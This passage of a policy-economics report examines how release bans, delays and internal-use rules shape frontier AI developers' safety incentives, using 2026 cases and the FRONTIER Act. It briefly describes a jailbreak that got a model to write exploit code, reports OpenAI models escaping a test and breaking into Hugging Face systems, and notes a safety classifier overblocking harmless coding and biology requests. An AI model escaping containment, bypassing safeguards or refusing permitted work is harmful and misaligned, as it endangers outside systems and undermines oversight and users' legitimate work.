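| Vaccines | Yes, but the policies changed expected profit, not the approval process | Partly, as for other drugs | Yes, but the policies mainly raised profit in the US | Clinical trials rose 2.5-fold, with no clear change in early research |
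| Implants | Not for the polymer suppliers, whose risk came from lawsuits | No, because suppliers could not predict lawsuits | Yes, to other industries | Implant innovation fell, but polymer patenting did not |
| Cars | Yes | Yes, with an exhaust test | Only by giving up their main market | Carmakers adopted the converter, but met the full limits late |
| Apps | No, fines came later | Poorly, because much depended on legal judgement | Yes, outside the EU | Investment and new apps fell by disputed amounts |

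Carmakers and drug companies could earn nothing in the American market from a product that wasn't approved, so they had a strong reason to pay for whatever approval required. The polymer suppliers had so little income at stake that they could leave the implant market. Both responses fit the basic condition for safety spending.

Measurement probably explains much of the difference between cars and drugs. A carmaker had to meet a numerical standard, while a drug company had to persuade FDA staff that its evidence was good enough. A release rule for frontier AI would be more like the drug law. A regulator can count how often a model refuses dangerous requests in a test, but it has to judge whether those requests resemble the ones criminals will make.

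The chance to sell elsewhere weakens a rule even if the company stays in the regulated market. Grabowski and Vernon found that after 1962, American drug companies increasingly launched their discoveries in Britain before the United States, or only in Britain. An AI developer can switch markets more easily because it does not need a foreign factory. Suppose that, in the running example, a regulator controls access to only 30% of the $10 billion in sales. The safety work still raises the chance of approval by 30 percentage points, but only $3 billion in sales now depends on approval. The work is therefore worth $900 million, slightly less than it costs.

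Five cases are too few to separate these features from everything else that differed between the industries. Also, unlike an AI model, none of these products could help build its own successor. A company may learn from a drug that the FDA refuses, but the drug can't help it research the next one. An AI developer can still use a refused model internally for that work, so an equally strict rule may influence AI developers less than it influenced drug companies or carmakers.

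## What happened when AI releases were blocked, delayed or restricted?

Governments and AI companies have held back several models, so there is some direct evidence of how developers respond when they can't release one. It matters who made the decision, because a government order tests how a developer reacts to a rule, while a company that chooses to wait may be acting from caution or fear of a future order, or its product may not be ready.

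| Model | Who decided | How long | What the developer changed | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Italy's data protection authority | About four weeks | Privacy notices, an opt-out and an age check | No retraining |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | About two months, until a related model went on general sale | Stronger safeguards | No known halt |
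| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US Department of Commerce | 18 days | A stricter filter | No known halt |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Until July | The first group of users | No known halt |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Shelved | The release plan | Base model reportedly reused |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Security and alignment work | Pretraining moved to January |

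### Italy's order against ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on so much of it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante listed the changes it wanted in April, and OpenAI restored the service on the 28th.

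OpenAI explained more clearly which personal data it used for training, gave Europeans a form for objecting to that use, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were old enough. These changes affected the website and the company's paperwork, but OpenAI did not have to retrain the model behind ChatGPT.

The basic condition for safety spending suggests why the order did not lead to larger changes. If Italy accounted for 2% of the $10 billion in the running example, a permanent ban would cost the developer $200 million. That would justify new forms and an age check, but not $1 billion of work on the model itself. Other European regulators were also examining ChatGPT, which put more revenue at risk and may explain why OpenAI offered the objection form outside Italy too.

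### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Department of Commerce lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day.

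The export controls therefore caused the suspension, and the evidence for this comes from the government as well as the company. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that a US official confirmed the directive, and Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. But the company went further than the directive, which did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). A developer that could verify nationality might have kept its American customers.

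The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave other models the same task and reports that all of them could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and cheaper models.

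Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in that finding. It says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders have heard mostly Anthropic's side. If Anthropic is right, though, the order resembled a test that safe and unsafe models fail equally often. More safety work on Fable 5 would not have protected the company much, because a determined researcher can probably find some narrow jailbreak in any current model. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

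To end the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests to the main model and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says that in more than 99% of cases the classifier stops the technique Amazon found, and that blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, after the model returned, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks.

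In both Italy and Washington, the developer satisfied the government with quick and relatively cheap changes to what surrounded a finished model, and neither government asked for a different model.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It said it would assign technical staff to help the evaluators and provide computing power for government testing and research. These commitments could influence development more than the classifier did, because Anthropic's staff now know that government testers will examine the next model before its general release. But the commitments are voluntary, and the testers will still receive a model that Anthropic has already paid to train.

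The order also restricted internal use, which deployment rules usually don't cover, by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from both models. Anthropic's two statements do not mention halting training. A newer Claude model was available by 9 August, when Willison quoted its standing instructions, which mention the suspension.

### What the suspension cost

In the running example, $10 billion of income arrives evenly over a 20-month lead, so an 18-day suspension would cost the developer about $300 million. If the developer sees a 20% chance of such a suspension after each release, the expected cost is $60 million per model. It would pay up to that amount for safeguards that removed the risk, but much less if it thought the government might act on a flaw that every model shares.

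Anthropic's actual loss from the suspension is hard to find in its accounts. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. The suspension fell almost entirely in the last weeks of the second quarter. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the suspension, and customers could still use the older Claude models. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when Fable 5 was available again.

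Anthropic's safeguards may have contributed to the slowdown. The company keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5 so that it can study jailbreaks, and it admits this policy hurts it with customers. thezvi counts the policy among the company's troubles in that quarter. If so, the lasting precautions may have hurt Anthropic more than the suspension did, but the quarterly totals don't show the two effects separately.

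The forecasting company FutureSearch used a financial model to estimate how the controls affected Anthropic's value. When the government lifted them, FutureSearch raised its pessimistic estimate of the company's value 90 days later from about $627 billion toward $720 billion, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Its worst-case date for the share sale moved from April 2028 into 2027. These are one forecaster's calculations, not market prices, but they suggest that a short suspension could affect investment by making very bad outcomes more likely without changing the most likely one much.

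Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic named the June restrictions in its prospectus and warned investors that similar actions could follow.

David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that this style of regulation has a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might hesitate before its next release. OpenAI still launched GPT-5.6 later in June, to what it called "a small group of trusted partners", as the government had asked, and released it more widely in July. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such oversight to become "the long-term default".

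OpenAI was free to refuse the government's request about GPT-5.6, but it had just seen the government take a rival's best model off the market, so its decision was not fully voluntary. Any chilling effect on research would also take longer to appear than one on releases, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.6 when the request came.

### Models that companies held back themselves

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without being ordered to. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company offered it only to selected partners, including firms that maintain critical infrastructure. These partners could use it to repair their own systems before attackers had a similar model.

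The restriction made safety work commercially useful to Anthropic, which had a very capable line of models that it did not want to sell to the public without better safeguards. In the month before it launched Fable 5, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It also set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, accepting that this would annoy customers, so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

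Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a barrier to release leading a company to put more resources into safety, and Anthropic set the barrier itself. Most of the extra effort went into classifiers and other defences around the model, although Anthropic also trained the model to decline dangerous requests. The company might have acted partly because it expected the government to object otherwise. It had been talking to several agencies for weeks before the launch.

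Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model it announced on 30 September. A limited release delays some income without giving it up and lets the developer learn from the first users.

OpenAI went further and halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. It stopped the rollout without a regulator's involvement, even though it had already paid to develop the model.

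OpenAI has reportedly reused GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, the raw result of pretraining. If so, shelving Astra cost the company much less than it spent on training the model. Suppose a developer has spent $8 billion on training, $6 billion of it on pretraining, and can build its next product on the same base. Cancelling the release then wastes at most $2 billion, plus any sales lost in the meantime. The developer loses less by being cautious about each release, which is good for safety. But a refusal to allow a release is also a weaker incentive to be careful about what it pretrains.

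### A delay before training

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay at a much earlier stage of development. It had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. In an essay that also proposed new laws, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

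Anthropic changed more during this delay than it had to change to get Fable 5 back, and the changes could alter the model itself. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It is also improving its pretraining data and, before it adopts major new training methods, checking whether they are safe and whether people can monitor the results.

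Much of the other work protects the company as well as the public. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Someone who stole an unreleased model could do great harm with it, but the model is also Anthropic's most valuable property, so even a company that cared only about profit would pay for some of this security.

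Six weeks is a significant delay in this industry. Amodei said that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months. By that estimate, the delay uses up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese models, if nobody else waits. In the running example, releasing six weeks late would cost the developer about $700 million.

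Anthropic's actual loss is probably smaller, because while it waits it can use the computers for paying customers and its researchers can improve other parts of the next model. But AI research has been speeding up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. At that pace, any progress that does have to wait for pretraining would have taken 12 weeks the year before.

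thezvi had concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The November delay counts against that, since Anthropic did not make it conditional on what its rivals do. It is still a brief delay by a company with plenty of cash and unusual control over its shareholders, so it says little about what other developers would do voluntarily.

### How investors reacted

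Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9%, from $91.88 to $106.45, on the day the delay was announced. This added roughly $190 billion to the company's value, based on the share count implied by CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. If the delay caused the rise, investors must have expected caution to be very profitable.

Other explanations are more plausible. The shares had risen 11% on the previous trading day, before the announcement, in what finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 27* (2026) describes as a broad recovery led by technology companies. They were already up 10.5% around midday on 30 November, which finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) attributes to a continuing rebound in AI shares.

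The company had other good news. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists a higher estimate of Anthropic's revenue and its addition to a major share index, which obliges some funds to buy its shares. The article lists the training delay as bad news. UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start* reports that the investment bank Baird began covering the company on the same Monday, with a favourable rating and a target price of $125.

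Economists try to isolate the effect of an announcement with an event study. They estimate how much the share price would have moved with the market anyway, and check whether the remainder is large compared with the share's normal daily swings. This works badly for a company on its seventh day of trading, because there is too little history to know what is normal. Anthropic's shares had lost 26.5% over four days in their first week, and they rose by another 8% on 3 December. A rise of 15.9% is large even by that standard, but the method also cannot separate two pieces of company news that arrive on the same day.

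Even an isolated price change would be hard to interpret, because a share price reacts to the difference between the news and what investors expected. If investors had feared a six-month delay, the announcement of a six-week one could raise the price even though the delay costs money. Some investors may already have known about the delay, because the October prospectus, as The Indian Express reported, mentioned a training delay that may have been the same one.

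The September calls for a slowdown seemed to produce the opposite reaction. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese company with a large investment in OpenAI, fell more than 11% after Amodei asked the industry to slow down and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him. Investors may have feared that OpenAI would grow more slowly. But a detailed review of a safety incident at OpenAI had come out shortly before, so some may have been reacting to the danger itself or to the chance of strict new laws.

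The investment firm Invesco expected the episode to pass quickly. It doubted that the developers were serious about slowing down, and noted that Anthropic had not changed its plans to spend nearly $520 billion on infrastructure. An investor who agreed could still sell, because even an unlikely slowdown can lower the value of a share. If a lasting slowdown would halve that value, and the calls for one raise its probability from zero to 20%, the share price should fall by 10%. Prices can therefore fall sharply even if most investors don't expect a slowdown, and recover while they still worry about one.

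SoftBank's fall and Anthropic's rise do not allow a fair comparison between an industry-wide slowdown and a delay by one company, because they involve different shares in different months, and Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public in September.

### Launches and investment in Europe

The EU's AI Act should eventually provide better evidence than any single order, because it applies to many companies for years. It is too early to measure its effects convincingly, because the European Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August 2026 and the duties for high-risk AI systems do not yet apply.

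Some AI products have reached Europe late for reasons other than the AI Act. Google opened its chatbot Bard to much of the world in May 2023 but to the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised privacy questions. Apple kept its new AI features off European iPhones until spring 2025, about five months after American customers got them, and blamed an EU competition law. Both delays began before the AI Act imposed any duties, so attributing every late European launch to the Act would exaggerate its effect.

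A late launch is also weak evidence that deployment rules shaped development. Google and Apple had built these products for the whole world and released them later in Europe.

Investment figures have a similar problem. European AI companies might raise less money than American ones because of the Act, or because they have less computing power, fewer wealthy investors and a smaller home market. Most of these differences existed before the Act, so researchers need to look at how the funding gap changes when particular duties take effect.

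### The missing comparison group

A researcher could measure the AI Act's effect on launch dates by comparing products it covers with similar products it doesn't. Suppose developers used to launch covered products in the EU 20 days after the United States, and the gap grew to 50 days once the Act's duties applied. If the gap for the other products grew from 20 days to 40 over the same period, the Act added about 10 days to the delay for covered products, and something else added about 20 days for both groups.

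Comparing Europe with America works less well for measuring how European law affects training. A developer usually trains one frontier model for both markets, so if European law makes that model safer or less ambitious, Americans get the changed model too. The comparison then shows no difference, even if the law has had a large effect.

Researchers could instead compare the number of models just above and just below the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Unusually many just below it would suggest that some developers were limiting their training runs to avoid the duties. But the most capable models use far more computation than that, so researchers would learn little about the companies that train them.

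The individual cases are even harder to interpret because the models were not chosen at random. The Department of Commerce restricted Fable 5, one of the most capable models on the market, from a company that was already spending heavily on safeguards. Anthropic also chose which model to delay. Comparing these models with ones that nobody held back would therefore mix the effect of the restriction with the effect of whatever made people worry about them.

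There is also no unaffected rival to compare with Anthropic. OpenAI received its own request from the government in the same month, and other frontier developers could see that they might receive one too. If all these companies, including Anthropic, had responded by spending more on safety, a researcher comparing Anthropic with the others would have seen no difference and wrongly concluded that the order had no effect.

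## Can a developer profit from a model it may not release?

A model that a regulator refuses to approve is still on the developer's computers. The developer can use it for research, train other models with its help, and mention it to investors.

### How an unreleased model earns money

The most direct benefit is faster research. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, a month before the company offered it to selected partners. Anthropic asked 130 employees how much the model increased their output, and the median answer was fourfold, according to The Decoder. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

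thezvi concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. On that view, customers pay for the current model, but much of a model's value to the company lies in how much sooner the next one arrives.

A developer can also use a model it isn't allowed to release to train another that it can release. In distillation, a large model answers many questions, and the developer trains a smaller model to give similar answers. The smaller model is cheaper to run and usually less capable, so it may have a better chance of passing a safety test.

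Suppose the regulator refuses the $10 billion model in the running example but would approve a distilled version that brings in $4 billion. A refusal then costs the developer $6 billion instead of $10 billion. Safety work that raises the large model's chance of passing by 30 percentage points is therefore worth $1.8 billion, down from $3 billion. Reusing the results of pretraining in a later product, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-6.1 Astra, similarly reduces the loss from a refusal and the value of safety work.

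An unreleased model can also support the company's valuation. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors, more than six times its total revenue up to then. Investors were paying for profits they expected later, and an impressive unreleased model can raise those expectations. The company can then spend the investors' money on computers and staff before the model has earned anything.

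A valuation is an estimate of future profits, so adding it to those profits would count the same money twice. The valuation also depends on eventual releases. If investors believed that regulators would block every future model, they would value the company mainly for what it already sells.

### When internal use cancels the incentive

So far, all $10 billion in the running example has depended on release. Now suppose that $7 billion of it comes from internal use, which the regulator does not control. The release-dependent profit falls to $3 billion. The safety work still costs $1 billion and still raises the chance of passing from 50% to 80%, but its value to the developer is now

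0.3 × $3 billion = $0.9 billion.

This is less than the work costs, so the developer doesn't do it. It expects $8.5 billion without the work and $8.4 billion with it.

The rule also can no longer stop the project. Investors would fund this model, which can earn money without being released, even with training costs of $8 billion. They would not fund a model that depended entirely on release, because its best expected profit before training costs was $7 billion. The regulator's test is as strict as before, but the developer trains the same model and does no extra safety work.

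The developer would do the work if at least $3.3 billion depended on release, so internal use would remove the incentive only if it accounted for more than about two-thirds of the total.

Internal profit reduces what the developer gains from passing the test only if it replaces income from release. If the model earned $7 billion internally and could still earn the full $10 billion from customers, the developer would still gain $10 billion by passing.

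| Source of profit | Value of the safety work | Expected profit without the work | Expected profit with the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion from release | $3 billion | $5 billion | $7 billion |
| $7 billion from internal use, $3 billion from release | $0.9 billion | $8.5 billion | $8.4 billion |
| $7 billion from internal use, $10 billion from release | $3 billion | $12 billion | $14 billion |

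Internal use is likely to replace sales when both need the same computers. A developer might be able to serve millions of customers or run thousands of copies of the model as researchers, but not both. Faster research can also reduce a model's sales because a better model replaces it sooner. As models become better researchers, more developers could therefore move from the last row of the table toward the middle row.

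A regulator could restore the incentive by making internal use depend on the same test. All $10 billion would again be at stake, and the safety work would be worth $3 billion.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a note that July, METR (2026) estimated what such a figure would mean for a researcher's whole job. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code. In a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, their total output rises by

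*M*<sup>β</sup> = 8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8 times,

where *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of time they used to spend on it. The gain is much less than eightfold because AI has not sped up the other half of the job. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, a related formula gives 2.3 to 2.7 times.

METR warns that new code may not be equivalent to old code. For example, a model might write more lines to do the same job. If half the code researchers now produce were padding, useful code would have risen fourfold, and the first formula would give a doubling.

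When researchers become more productive, the pace of AI progress increases by less than their productivity, because experiments also require computing power. If progress depended equally on researchers' work and computing power, and computing power stayed the same, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make progress only about 1.7 times as fast.

Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers. But it thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it, so the company could have underestimated the danger.

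In autumn 2026 METR used a more direct method, measuring how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. It had unusual access to the company, including to unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another post by the blogger thezvi, summarizes the results. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times.

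According to METR, AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. This is a smaller claim than saying AI doubled the speed of progress. If the speed doubled and AI accounted for 60% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed 1.4 times as fast as before even without AI's contribution, perhaps because it had more computing power and staff.

Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate. According to Zvi, someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise did not change. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report, so readers have to trust METR's conclusion that none would prevent further acceleration. The faster period is only about a year long, so there are few models to measure.

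Some evidence suggests that the effect is still modest. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected at most 1.3 times for the year, which is the bottom of METR's range. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its systems cannot yet design and develop their successors autonomously. Still, METR's central estimate was higher than its staff had expected, and Zvi takes the findings as a sign that full automation could be less than a year away.

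The important figure for a release rule is how much a refused model speeds up research beyond what the developer's existing models already do. Suppose the next model would take 12 months to build at the old pace. With its existing models, the developer does research 1.6 times as fast and builds the next model in 7.5 months. If it also uses the refused model, it does research twice as fast and finishes in six months. Each month of sales is worth $500 million in the running example, so getting the next model a month and a half sooner is worth about $750 million.

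The refused model would have to bring later models forward by a total of 14 months to earn $7 billion this way. Internal use therefore doesn't seem to cancel the incentive with current models, though it might with stronger ones. Anthropic's experience also suggests this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. He has an interest in emphasizing that loss, but if he is right, using the model internally did not make up for releasing it late.

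### What existing laws say about internal use

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents attacked real computer systems while developers were still testing the agents. In July, for example, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A condition on release would have come too late to prevent this.

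The EU's AI Act is unclear about whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. The Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the company's own use, which suggests that internal use can end the exemption. But that definition covers AI systems, meaning finished tools, while the main duties on frontier developers apply to the underlying models.

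The Act's definition of "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A recital adds that a developer's duties should not apply when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the same recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

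A developer could argue that a model used only to design its successor is a research model and so falls outside the definition. A regulator could reply that the work is essential to a later product and that the model has systemic risk. I think the regulator has the better case if thousands of employees use the model every day, and a much weaker one if a small team is experimenting with it. The Commission or a court will have to draw the line between these situations.

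OpenAI reported the July incident to the European AI Office and the public. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such incidents, but cautions that the EU's reporting duty may not clearly cover them.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI contain a more explicit exemption. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it publicly. A Chinese developer can therefore use a model for its own research without meeting these rules, although other Chinese laws, such as those on data and security, may still apply.

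California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use directly. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack reproduces, includes risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Large developers must publish a plan for managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks.

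The law makes developers assess internal use but gives the state no general power to stop it, so its effect depends on how seriously developers take their plans. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. In the running example, these laws would add some paperwork and the risk of a fine, but the developer could still earn the $7 billion from internal use without passing a test.

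### A waiting period before a model helps to build the next

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified outsiders test powerful models for four dangers, including automated research that could speed up the other three. Under that proposal, the government could block or deter only deployment. His principles of 30 November would extend its power to training and internal use.

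Amodei also proposed a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company has postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

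A wait delays the next model only slightly as long as new models add little to research. In the earlier calculation, the existing models let research go at 1.6 times the old pace, and the developer can keep using them during the wait. The table shows how many months the next model would take at different research speeds with the new model's help.

| Research speed with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
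|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old pace | 6.0 months | 6.1 months | 6.6 months |
| 10 times the old pace | 1.2 months | 1.6 months | 3.7 months |

If a new model made research twice as fast, a 90-day wait would delay the next model by about 18 days. If it made research ten times as fast, the same wait would triple the time to the next model. A fixed wait would therefore have the most effect when AI was improving fastest, which supports the comparison with a control rod. By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the next model by about three days if research were twice as fast, and by about 12 days if it were ten times as fast.

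A fixed wait gives people time to study a model but does not reward the developer for making it safer. An agency could create a reward by allowing a model with good evidence of safety to be deployed after two months and making others wait six. At twice the old pace, the shorter wait would bring the next model forward by about 0.8 months. That is worth $400 million in the running example, too little to cover the cost of $1 billion of safety work. At ten times the old pace, the shorter wait would save about 3.4 months, worth $1.7 billion, which would more than cover the cost.

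Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stricter precautions begin. A threshold could let developers avoid a wait when a model adds little to research, but people would have to agree on when a model had crossed it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research, and Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that the company appears to have crossed it already. A developer that decides alone has a commercial reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed the threshold.

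### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed American proposal to restrict models before release. Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 23 July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use. But the bill would require a large developer's published safety plan to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to deploy it. The developer would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use.

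Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed outside assessor, which could see unredacted records at any time. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

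This would help in an emergency but do little to change ordinary development decisions. Suppose the developer that earns $7 billion internally over 20 months sees a 2% chance of a 90-day order. Its expected loss is about $21 million, far too little to justify $1 billion of safety work. To influence those decisions more, the bill would have to make internal use depend on passing an assessment.

The fines could also be smaller than the gains. The same developer would earn about $11.5 million a day from internal use, while breaking an emergency order would cost it up to $10 million a day for each violation. But a developer could commit several violations at once, and wilful ones would be crimes, which executives would probably fear more than the fine.

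The bill defines a model as acceptably safe if it has enough protection for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer can meet this standard with an ambitious model that has only a small net benefit, which is the same weakness Guerreiro and colleagues found in approval rules.

The bill was still in committee in early December 2026. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may instead advance a revised version without him. The revised version would require companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models, and would override only state AI laws that are less strict. The original would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk.

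Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill. Keith (2026) explains in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Democrats will then control the committee that handles it. This improves the prospects of Trahan's version in the House, though President Trump could still veto it.

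WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two other proposals that go further in some respects. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways of shutting down advanced systems. A planned bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban the development of "superintelligence", which they define partly as AI that can match human cognitive performance. The ban might therefore cover systems that many developers are already trying to build.

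### Could anyone enforce a rule inside the company?

A regulator can see when a product goes on sale, but internal use leaves no public trace. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining its next model, so outsiders cannot confirm that the company delayed pretraining by six weeks. The blog accepts that something changed, because Anthropic had told investors in its prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

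The 14-day wait is harder to check because safety work is exempt. If staff use a new model to build a tool that finds mistakes in training data, the tool could make the next model both safer and more capable. Anthropic decides whether building it counts as safety work.

Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators permanently inside each company, with access like an employee's. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he writes that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows its stated practices. METR's study of Anthropic shows that outsiders with good access can learn things that public information does not reveal. But Zvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

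I think evaluators could enforce a simple rule, such as a 60-day ban on using a certain model for any research, by checking which models each team ran. A rule with a broad safety exemption would require them to judge the purpose of each project, often relying on the company's explanation.

### Objections to earlier intervention

A government that can halt research inside a company could abuse that power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who would restrict it. He also objects that regulating frontier developers, which can afford large legal teams, lets established companies write the rules and keep others out.

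The FRONTIER Act would seriously limit official power. If the developer requested a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order there, and the developer could then go to court. Each order would have to state how the developer could get it lifted, and Congress would receive a copy. The Foundation for American Innovation defends the bill partly because the department would intervene only when a risk was imminent. The bill would also bar other federal officials from restricting a frontier model on those grounds, though they could try to rely on others.

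Those limits do less to address Le Pogam's second objection. Exempting small companies from the heaviest duties helps them at first, but a company that grows enough to challenge the leaders will face those duties, which the leaders already have the staff to handle.

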